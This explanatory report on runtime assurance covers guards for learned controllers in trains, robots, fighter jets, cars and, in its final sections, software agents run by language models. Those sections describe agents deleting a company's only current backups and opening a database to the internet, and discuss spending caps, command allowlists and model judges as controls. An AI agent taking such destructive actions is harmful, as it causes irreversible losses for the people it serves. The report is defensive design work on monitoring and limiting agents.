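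The envelope is hard only if the untrusted controller cannot bypass the monitor and command the brakes or motors directly. Nesti and colleagues did this with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual ones. The learned controller ran on one virtual computer. The monitor and the fallback controller ran on the other, which was the only one that could send commands to the motors. The locomotives on which a crew member could block PTC's brake command lacked this separation.

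### The recoverable set

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback controller can still slow the train to the Frankford curve's 50 mph limit in time. A train travelling at 40 m/s (about 89 mph) 300 m before the curve has not yet broken that limit, but ordinary braking can no longer slow it enough before it reaches the curve, so a monitor that waited for a violation would act too late.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback controller keeps the system within its safe limits from then on and brings it to a stable condition. For a train approaching a curve, these are the combinations of distance d and speed v on or below the braking curve, v = √(v_L² + 2bd).

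The set depends on the fallback controller as well as on the hazard. A train with weaker brakes has to be moving more slowly at the same distance from the hazard. For more complicated systems, designers usually have to estimate the set. An estimate that is too large is dangerous because the monitor will accept states from which the fallback cannot recover. An estimate that is too small is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary and wastes some of the untrusted controller's ability. The ACSES braking formula errs toward a set that is too small.

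The monitor also checks the system only at intervals, so the system could be inside the set at one check and beyond recovery at the next. To prevent this, the monitor can predict the state a proposed command would lead to and allow the command only if that state is recoverable.

### Switching to a fallback

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. A network with 769 adjustable numbers balanced the rod, and a standard hand-designed controller served as the fallback.

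They estimated the fallback's recoverable set and reduced the pendulum's four measurements, two angles and two speeds of rotation, to a single index. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated set. The monitor checked the index every two milliseconds and switched to the fallback when it reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1, because a single threshold could have made control switch back and forth. The monitor also checked for late outputs from the network.

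In the researchers' example, a push knocked the pendulum off balance and the network drove it further toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. The monitor checked only the current state because there was little computing time to predict the next one. The researchers acknowledged that a bad command could in theory carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set between checks, but this never happened in their tests.

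They then built a guard for a wheeled rover on a 20-metre course of corridors. The rover's network had learned in simulation, by trial and error, to steer using distances from a laser scanner. Deriving a recoverable set for the whole task would have been difficult, so they defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and stopped the rover in the inner zone. When they sent the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

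In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's commands, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more than usual, but the zones slowed it and it finished without a collision. This result calls for some caution because the attack removed a limit that the side zones depended on. The team had made those zones small to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor, and considered them adequate because the network's speed could not exceed 1 m/s. Amtrak made a similar assumption when it judged the northbound curve safe for trains that obeyed the speed limit before it. A guard for the rover's sides should allow for 3 m/s, whatever the network normally commands.

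### The robot that left its path

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design more systematically. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of a set path, as a delivery robot might on a pavement. The fallback was a simple program that steers toward a point farther along the path. It had two versions, a slower one that could recover from more positions and a faster one that could recover sooner.

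They first ran 4,000 simulations in which the robot's motion followed their equations exactly. In each one, they reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor looked ahead by one control step, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path.

Next, they used a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot on circular paths. They varied how far ahead the monitor looked and again injected faults.

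| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in the realistic simulator | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With the shortest look-ahead, the robot ended up more than 11 m away, despite a proof that it would stay in its 1 m corridor. The proof was correct for the equations, but they left out some of the ways a real robot slips and responds late. A longer look-ahead made the monitor switch to the fallback sooner and gave the fallback more room.

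In the realistic simulator, half a second seemed to be enough. On the real robot, 3 of 129 interventions at that setting broke the 1 m limit, all three in tests that combined the two fallback versions. At 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

The researchers tested a learned controller separately from the fault tests. They trained a network to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot, a method called behaviour cloning. The network then drove an urban test track three times with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, excluding interventions at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attributed to breaks in the path data. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path.

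Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a system would fail. The fault tests are more informative about the guard, because they deliberately made the untrusted controller misbehave. They also support treating that controller as a black box, since the monitor did not need to identify the cause of the bad steering.

Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision and at most 4.13, out of 50 available. Most of the computation happened beforehand. Calculating the recoverable set for one version of the fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

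### Correcting each command

A safety filter changes each of the learned controller's commands as little as necessary, whereas switching takes control away from it completely. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or positive in the states the filter should keep the system in and negative in all others. The filter limits how quickly h can fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero.

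For the approach to a curve, a suitable function is

h = v_L² + 2bd − v²

It is positive when the train is slower than the braking curve allows. As the train moves, d shrinks at a rate v, and the speed changes at a rate a, the train's acceleration. The rate of change of h is therefore

dh/dt = −2bv − 2va

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α = 0.1 per second, h may lose at most a tenth of its current value per second. Substituting for dh/dt and dividing by 2v gives a limit on the acceleration:

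a ≤ −b + αh/(2v)

A train is travelling at 40 m/s toward a curve with a limit of 22.35 m/s (50 mph), and its braking rate b is 0.9 m/s². At 1,000 m from the curve, h is 499.5 + 1,800 − 1,600, or about 700. The filter allows an acceleration of at most −0.9 + 0.1 × 700/80, which is about −0.03 m/s², so the train has to slow very slightly.

The table repeats the calculation at other distances, always for a train at 40 m/s.

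| Distance to the curve | h (m²/s²) | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 1,600 | +1.10 m/s² |
| 1,200 m | 1,060 | +0.42 m/s² |
| 1,000 m | 700 | −0.03 m/s² |
| 700 m | 160 | −0.70 m/s² |
| 611 m | 0 | −0.90 m/s² |

If the controller's commanded acceleration is below the limit, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the limit. A driver who asked for +0.2 m/s² at 1,200 m would notice nothing, but the same request at 700 m would produce firm braking. In practice, a train that had been under the filter since 1,200 m would already be going slower than 40 m/s by 700 m.

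When h is zero, v = √(v_L² + 2bd), which is the PTC braking curve. On this curve, the filter requires the full braking rate b. An idealised PTC system with the same brakes would do nothing until 611 m and then apply them fully. The filter begins to slow the train at about 1,010 m and increases the braking gradually. If α were 1 per second, it would begin at about 650 m, so a larger α makes the filter brake later and more abruptly.

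This filter never requires more braking than b while h is positive, so a train that can always brake at b can always comply. For other systems, finding a function h that guarantees this can be very difficult. Jäger and colleagues note that limits on the motors can leave the filter with no permissible command, and that commands may alternate rapidly near the boundary and wear out the equipment. When a controller sets several things at once, such as steering and speed, the filter must also solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest acceptable command.

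Another approach is to mix the commands of the untrusted and fallback controllers, giving the fallback more weight near the boundary. This is smoother than switching, but two safe commands can have an unsafe average. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the post.

Researchers sometimes train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, but that network also needs checking. Henzinger and colleagues check it during operation, over only the states that the system could reach in the next few moments. Each check has to look ahead by the time the fail-safe response needs plus two monitoring intervals, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result. If a vehicle needs three seconds to stop and the monitor runs every tenth of a second, each check has to look 3.2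 seconds ahead. In a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft, they found that such a monitor could detect faults in the barrier function with little extra computing.

### Blocking actions that break a rule

Some safety requirements are logical rules rather than limits on a continuous quantity. For example, a train must not enter a section of track until the previous train has left it. Shielding enforces such rules by blocking any action that would break them or make a later violation unavoidable. Interlocking in signal boxes has long worked in a similar way, preventing a signaller from clearing two conflicting routes.

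A simple example can show why a shield has to look ahead. A train can move zero, one, two or three sections of track per minute. Each minute, the controller can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and the train then moves at the new speed. The train is going at speed two, with four clear sections before a stop signal.

| Action | New speed | Clear sections left | Can the train still stop in time? |
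|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 3 | 1 | No |
| Keep the same speed | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Slow down | 1 | 3 | Yes |

If the train sped up, it would stay short of the signal in that minute but have only one section left. In the next minute it could slow only to speed two, so it would have to pass the signal. The shield therefore blocks speeding up and lets the controller choose between the other two actions.

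A computer can work out the blocked actions in advance. It marks every state in which the train has already broken the rule, then every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the recoverable set for this kind of system. If other trains can move or signals can change, the computer assumes the worst case.

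The resulting list of blocked actions is easy to inspect, unlike a neural network. But shielding needs a finite list of states, which can become very long. Ten variables with ten values each produce ten billion combinations. Shielding therefore suits a small set of decisions, such as whether to enter a junction, better than the full motion of a vehicle. Zheng and colleagues propose using it alongside switching, so a designer can use different methods for different hazards.

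### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS is mainly meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. They can happen when a pilot becomes disoriented, concentrates on something else, or faints because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system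 pulled it up.

Auto GCAS has to meet three requirements, in this order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose comes last because of the harm false alarms can do. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) points out that fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and that false alarms would disrupt their work and reduce their trust in the system. To avoid false alarms, the system has to wait until almost the last moment and then use the strongest recovery it is allowed. At 200 m/s, pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 5 g takes roughly 140 m of height. A 3 g pull would take about 270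 m, so the system would have to intervene much earlier.

PTC has the opposite bias, and usually brakes early in case the brakes are poor.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may just include one later incident. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher figure as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft.

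Although these figures come from organisations that developed the system, they are easier to believe than a railroad's count of prevented accidents, which depends on a guess about what the engineer would have done. Auto GCAS intervenes only when a crash is seconds away, and cockpit recordings can show that the pilot was unconscious.

Before the system entered service, the Air Force tested it on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate under similar conditions is below about one in 560. A guard this reliable can be useful because it is needed only after the pilot has failed.

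It was also cheap to install, since many F-16s already had suitable computers. Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor and pilot who made the case for it, calculated that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft. PTC's costs, by contrast, far exceeded its safety benefits in the official estimate.

Auto GCAS is imperfect evidence for guarding learned controllers. It contains no machine learning and its untrusted controller is a human pilot, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes. The pilot can also override it, although an unconscious pilot cannot, so it is not strictly a hard envelope. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is closer to the learned case. It applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a research aircraft, and explains that runtime assurance can supervise complex flight software as well as human pilots.

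### What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a guarded system stays safe depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how much an inaccurate model can matter. The train filter has a similar weakness because it assumes the brakes respond immediately. With the eight-second delay in the ACSES formula, a train that reached the braking curve at 40 m/s would travel another 320 m before slowing, and enter the 50 mph curve at about 73 mph. A designer could allow for the delay by calculating h for the train's predicted position and speed eight seconds later.

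The monitor also needs accurate information about the current state. If the filter used a distance of 1,000 m when the train was 700 m from the curve, it would require almost no braking when the train needed 0.7 m/s². Small errors are easy to handle by subtracting the largest likely error from the distance. A completely wrong location is much harder to allow for, and Bostian probably made that mistake too.

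Even a perfect monitor is useless if the fallback controller cannot keep the system safe. A penalty brake that works well on dry rails can fail to stop a train in time on slippery ones, and stopping a vehicle in fast traffic may be dangerous. The fallback therefore has to work in the conditions that are most likely to make the untrusted controller fail.

The monitor and fallback must also not share the faults of the controller they guard. On the Cambrian line, one software failure both removed the speed restrictions and left them showing on the signallers' screen. A second neural network used as a monitor could have the same problem, since two networks trained on similar data may miss the same object. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) says such shared faults are common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or sensors to reduce them.

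Separating the software does not prevent every shared failure. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as things a safety analysis has to check for such failures. Nesti and colleagues' rover ran its network and monitor on separate virtual computers, but both used distances from the same laser scanner. If the laser passed through a glass door, the network could steer toward the door and the monitor would receive no reading that triggered a stop.

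## What takes the place of a known speed limit on the road and in software?

Railways are unusually simple places to drive. The train stays on its track, the railroad knows where each curve is and how sharp it is, signals keep most other trains away, and stopping in the wrong place usually causes only a delay. Designers of guards for cars and software agents have to replace these facts with measurements, estimates or judgments, any of which can be wrong.

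### What the railway supplies

Because a train can move only along its track, its distance from a curve and its speed are enough to decide when to brake. A car also has a sideways position and a direction, so it can swerve around an obstacle as well as brake. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop. If it accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² instead, it can move over by 2 m within about 30 m. But the swerve is safe only if the next lane is empty, so the monitor has to know about that lane too. There are also far more situations to check. If each quantity can take 100 values, a car described by two coordinates, a direction and a speed has 100 million combinations, and a second car raises that to 10 quadrillion.

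The shape of the track also fixes the limit for a train, so the overturning speed at Frankford Junction was the same in rain and sunshine. But a car usually slides before it tips, and the speed at which it slides depends on the tyres' grip. On a flat bend with a radius of 100 m, a car with good grip on a dry road can take the bend at up to about 63 mph. If rain halves the grip, the maximum falls to 44 mph, and on ice with an eighth of the dry grip it is 22 mph. A stored limit for that bend would have to assume ice all year or depend on an estimate of the grip.

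PTC also has the train's precise position and a surveyed track to compare it with. A car's satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, which may be enough to place the car on a parallel road with a different limit.

Signals normally reserve a section of track for one train, so little else moves in front of it. On a busy road, a driver follows a car that may brake at any moment, and the point where the driver must be able to stop moves with that car. Railways have the same difficulty when they let two trains share a section at restricted speed, and PTC protects trains much less well there.

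A stopped train is nearly always safe, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. In software, refusing a command usually leaves everything as it was, but stopping a program halfway through moving a database can leave some records in the old place and some in the new one.

### Speed limits from signs and maps

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is the closest road equivalent to PTC's speed enforcement. It works out the road's speed limit. Advisory systems warn a driver who exceeds the limit, while active systems hold the car back by making the accelerator harder to press or limiting the engine's power. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, uses these terms in its *Intelligent speed assistance protocol*.

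Most systems combine a camera with a digital map. The camera reads signs, including temporary ones at roadworks that the map does not contain. The map supplies the limit where no sign is in view, such as just after a turning. When the two give different limits, the software has to select one. The map may be out of date, or the camera may have read a sign meant for an exit lane.

ISA has been compulsory in new cars sold in the European Union since 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements:

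- The system must recognise a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.
- In a road test, it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance overall, and at least 80% on each of three types of road.
- It must either warn the driver or try to hold the car to the limit. The manufacturer chooses which.
- Manufacturers that use maps must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

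These requirements apply in good conditions, not in fog, heavy rain or snow, or when signs are damaged or hidden. The system also doesn't have to handle limits that vary with the weather or the time of day, and may assume the most common case. For example, France lowers its motorway limit from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a car that kept showing 130 could still comply.

ISA is much weaker than PTC even when it has the correct speed limit. If the driver is only slightly over the limit, a warning system may wait six seconds before it makes a sound, which must end within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver. A system that controls speed must let the driver override it by pressing the accelerator harder. The driver can also switch ISA off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

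PTC also brakes before a lower limit begins, whereas ISA's deadlines start at the sign. Suppose a car passes a sign at 80 mph where the limit drops to 50, as it did for Train 188. The system has two seconds to recognise the limit and another 1.5 seconds to respond, and by then the car is about 125 m past the sign. The regulation caps deceleration at 3 m/s², so the car would need at least another 130 m to reach 50 mph. Slowing this late is acceptable where the lower limit marks the edge of a village and the driver can see the houses, but not where it marks a bend that the car could not take at 80 mph.

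The regulation also lets ISA switch off while an automated system is controlling the car's speed. The EU designed ISA to assist human drivers, so a manufacturer that wants an independent speed limit on a learned controller has to provide one separately.

### How often the number is wrong

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove three cars on public roads and checked the speed limits they displayed. It calculated the share of the distance over which each car displayed the correct limit, as the EU test does, and the share of limit changes the car got right. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives results for the worst and best cars.

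| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Accuracy by distance and accuracy at changes of limit differ because most driving happens between changes. Suppose a 100-mile route has 40 changes of limit, and the system gets ten of them wrong for a quarter of a mile each. It is right for 97.5% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes. A driver depends on the system most at the changes, because between them he has had time to learn the limit. A display that wrongly showed 80 mph through the Frankford curve would still have scored very well by distance on the trip from Washington to New York.

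All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Checking each reading against a list of legal limits would catch those errors, but not a plausible wrong number, such as 40 mph on a 30 mph street.

Thatcham wants regulators to test accuracy at limit changes as well. Euro NCAP (2024), the European body that rates the safety of new cars, has drafted a scoring system that does this and gives equal points for exceeding 80% on each measure. The MG's 74.3% would have missed the threshold for limit changes. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that such errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off".

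These error rates are a good reason for the override. A driver who passes 20 limit changes in a day would meet about two errors in the BMW and five in the MG. Without the override, some of those errors would hold the car well below the speed of the surrounding traffic. Auto Świat's *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy* reports leaks of a Commission plan for cars that brake automatically for speed limits from 2030. Such cars would need to be considerably more accurate at limit changes than the ones Thatcham tested.

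### Limiters ordered by a court

Some American states have decided that the worst offenders pose a greater risk than a limiter that enforces the wrong limit. Virginia's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets judges order a limiter for drivers convicted of going over 100 mph. Officials told WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* that no other state had fully implemented such a programme. According to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, a court or the DMV can also require a limiter for racing or for too many penalty points.

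The device uses satellite positioning to look up the speed limit and stops the car from accelerating past it. At a demonstration in Arlington, a driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 on another.

The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires offenders to fit a limiter to every vehicle they own and bars them from driving a vehicle without one. Tampering is a crime, and the device must record attempts to bypass it and be able to send its log to the authorities within 24 hours. PTC also relies on logs and penalties to stop engineers from switching it off, but Virginia's rule is harder to enforce because an offender could borrow a friend's car.

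About 100 Virginia drivers had received speed limiters by early November. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal report to describe the early problems. Some devices have misidentified the road the car is on, so a driver on a highway with a 65 mph limit might be held to the 35 mph limit of a street beside it. One offender has got into trouble for trying to interfere with the device.

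The limiter has an override for merging and emergencies, but it allows only 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, twice each time the driver starts the car. The driver cannot extend it, so the device still enforces a hard limit by preventing acceleration beyond 5 mph above the speed limit it has looked up. Fortune reports that each state can decide whether to activate an override button, and that the authorities would receive an alert whenever a driver pressed it.

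The limiter also cannot apply the brakes. If a car enters a 35 mph zone at 65 mph, the device can only cut the power and let the car coast. If the car slowed at, say, 0.5 m/s², it would take about 600 m to reach 35 mph, and on a steep downhill it might not slow at all. The device can therefore keep a driver from reaching 100 mph on a flat road, which is its main purpose, but it cannot ensure that the car is at the right speed at a particular place.

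Elsewhere, the laws are mostly at an earlier stage. Hurd lists Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland as putting similar programmes in place. Illinois's law, which the governor signed in June 2026, requires a limiter after two offences in a year, according to Miletich's *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. The District of Columbia has also passed a law. New York City's transport commissioner would not commit to a start date when questioned in late October, Sussman (2026) reported in *DOT Still Doesn't Know When It Will Launch the 'Stop Super Speeder'*. Even Virginia had not finished its rules when its law took effect. In late July, the state agency in charge was only announcing that it intended to write the detailed regulation, in the Commission on the Virginia Alcohol Safety Action Program's *Notice of Intended Regulatory Action*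 (2026).

A hundred drivers over four months is too small a sample to show whether limiters prevent crashes. Supporters point to ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, and credit them with reducing repeat offences. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, since an interlock measures the driver's breath directly and doesn't need to identify the road the car is on.

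### A safe distance instead of a safe speed

A car that obeys the speed limit can still hit the one in front. Avoiding that requires a minimum following distance, which changes whenever either car speeds up or slows down. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated cars that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, includes a formula for this distance.

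The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind accelerates as hard as it can until it responds, then brakes at a rate it can be sure of. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car has response time ρ, maximum acceleration a, and guaranteed braking rate b. B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

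The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the braking distance of the car in front, which the formula subtracts because that car also moves forward while it stops. If the car in front is stationary, the last term is zero, and the rest is the PTC formula for a stop target with an allowance for accelerating during the delay.

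Take two cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car in front. If the car behind can be sure of braking at 4 m/s², the terms are

15 + 0.25 + 31²/8 − 30²/16 = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 m.

With guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the third term falls to about 80 m and the gap to 39 m.

| Guaranteed braking of the car behind | Minimum gap | Gap in time at 30 m/s |
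|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 119 m | 4.0 s |
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s |

Drivers often learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 60 m at this speed. That gap is enough under the formula only if the car behind can reliably brake at about 4.8 m/s² or more.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to brake at rate b or harder after its response time. If it does, and the front car never brakes harder than B, the rear car cannot hit the front car. A program can check this rule just as PTC checks a braking curve, whatever network is driving.

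The engineer of a hard envelope has to choose b and B, and every choice has a drawback. If cars are 5 m long and travel at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour with 79 m gaps and about 2,450 with 39 m gaps. Other drivers also move into long gaps, and each time one does, the car behind has to drop back again. Assuming strong brakes avoids these problems, but the assumption may be false on a wet road. If a car keeps a 39 m gap on the assumption that it can brake at 6 m/s² but it manages only 4, the gap is 40 m too short.

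The value of B can also be wrong. A car that hits a stationary lorry stops far more quickly than its brakes could stop it. If it stopped instantly, the car behind would need about 135 m.

The two speeds and the actual gap are also measurements, usually from cameras, radar or both. If the car in front is doing 25 m/s and the system measures 30 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 79 m when the following car needs 96 m. A designer can manage small errors like this by using the lowest speed for the car in front that is consistent with the measurement. The formula doesn't help if the system fails to detect the car in front.

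### When the monitor and the controller share their eyes

In many automated cars, a neural network turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, which the controller uses to choose the car's path. If the safety monitor uses the same list, one perception error can mislead both. For example, if the network misses a pale lorry against a bright sky, the controller won't brake for it, and the monitor won't detect the danger even though it applies its formula correctly.

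At curves, PTC does not rely on the engineer to know where the train is. It would have received its information about the Frankford curve from transponders on the track, and whatever confused Bostian about his location that night could not have changed what they transmitted. Road designers can partly achieve the same independence between monitor and controller by giving the monitor its own sensor.

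Suppose the camera network misses one obstacle in 10,000. A monitor that uses the network's list of obstacles adds no protection against those misses. A monitor with its own radar that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would lower the combined rate to one in 10 million if the two sensors' misses were unrelated. They are probably related, because heavy rain can affect both sensors and small objects are hard for either to detect. If the radar misses one in 100 of the obstacles that the camera missed, the combined rate is one in a million, which is still 100 times lower than with a monitor that uses the network's list.

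Radar has an advantage here because it measures distance and relative speed directly. It can detect that something large is 60 m ahead and not moving without identifying it as a lorry. But it also picks up bridges and metal covers in the road, so a monitor that relies on it may brake unnecessarily. The separation also has to continue all the way to the brakes. If the car's software first merges radar and camera data in a single network, the monitor is again using a list that one error can corrupt.

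Zheng and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which the perception system reports how far its output can be trusted. Its description of a pedestrian, for example, would include the evidence for that classification, the uncertainty in the position, and the conditions in which the network is normally reliable. Outside those conditions, the system would report "unknown", and the monitor could slow the car. This should help with fog or a dirty lens, which the system can detect. It helps less when the network is confident but wrong, as with the lorry, so it can supplement an independent sensor but not replace one.

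### Limits for a whole trip

Most runtime assurance for vehicles covers the next few seconds. The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested in 2025 slowed down near walls, and Jäger and colleagues' robot stayed close to its path. Neither monitor checked whether the vehicle was going to the right place, so a car with a similar monitor could drive safely past the depot where it was supposed to collect a delivery.

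In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) designed a monitor for this kind of error. They describe a trip by the checkpoints the car must visit, its destination, the areas it must stay out of, and the fuel it has left. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next several steps. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or if it could no longer complete the trip. The car then stays in its lane, slows down, and tries to keep the trip possible.

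This extends the idea of a recoverable set from braking to planning. Suppose a car has enough fuel for 50 km and must drive 20 km to a checkpoint, then another 25 km to its destination. It has 5 km to spare, so a 6 km detour would make the trip impossible, even if every metre of it is safe to drive. A monitor has to reject the detour before the car takes it, just as PTC has to brake the train before it reaches a curve.

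The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator by inserting faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, head toward a restricted area, or waste fuel. They ran 108 trips with each of six arrangements, four of which appear below.

| Monitor | Successful trips | Faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
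| Trip rules, checking the present state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Vehicle safety and trip rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The success rates are uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way, so the improvement in the last row is too large to be chance. The zeros are less informative because the researchers gave the Simplex monitor no information about checkpoints or fuel, so it could not detect such faults. The zeros confirm that a vehicle-level guard does not protect the trip, which was predictable from its design.

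The monitor in the third row had the trip rules and detected 41% of the faults, yet the success rate did not change. It often reacted only after the trip was in serious trouble. It also intervened about 30 times per trip on average, compared with five for the look-ahead monitor.

Even with the look-ahead check, 27% of the trips failed, which remains an obstacle. Computation time is not one, because the check took only 0.08 milliseconds per step. The simulator also gave the monitor a correct map of the checkpoints and restricted areas, whereas a real car would have to know about a street that had closed that morning. Temporary speed restrictions pose the same problem. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the rule-based planner with a neural network that had learned to drive on a simulated highway, and the network did not avoid the trip-level faults by itself.

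### Limits a program can count

Language models now run as agents, carrying out tasks by sending commands to other software. An agent might rent computers, change a company's network settings or delete old files. It has no speed or position, but some limits on it are as easy to enforce as a speed limit.

The simplest software equivalent of a known speed limit is a spending cap. A small program, often called a gate, sits between the agent and the payment system, adds up what the agent has spent, and blocks any purchase that would take the total over the cap. It needs only the amount of each purchase. The cap is hard if the agent has no other way to pay, for instance because only the gate has the account's credentials.

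Even a cap can need something like a braking curve, because some costs can't be stopped immediately once the agent has committed to them. Suppose an agent may spend $500 on rented computers, and the machines it is running cost $60 an hour and take ten minutes to shut down. Shutting them down will cost up to $10, so the gate has to start the shutdown when spending reaches $490.

A list of permitted commands works similarly. The gate allows only the commands on the list, and an administrator can also limit which files or machines each command may affect. Like a shield's blocked actions, the list is easy to inspect and does not depend on how the agent reached its decision.

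The same command can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free space on a database's disks. On a backup volume that is 95% full, the agent finds a folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups in progress, and deletes the contents. The folder holds the only current copies from which the company can restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is correctly written.

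In another example, an agent tries to fix a database connection that keeps timing out. It concludes that a firewall is blocking the traffic and opens the database to the whole internet. The agent is allowed to change firewall settings, so a rule that checks permissions will let the change through.

A more specific rule would have prevented either accident. The gate could block any command that deletes the newest backup or opens a database to the public. Both rules can be checked with a count or a list, and companies should use them. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, as a railroad has to enter each curve in its database. A railroad can survey its track and know it has found every curve, but nobody can list every way a permitted command could do damage.

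### Rules that need judgment

A gate cannot evaluate the rule "do no damage" by counting. Whether deleting a folder is damage depends on what the folder contains, who needs it and whether another copy exists. To handle this, He and Yu have other language models judge each proposed change before the gate carries it out.

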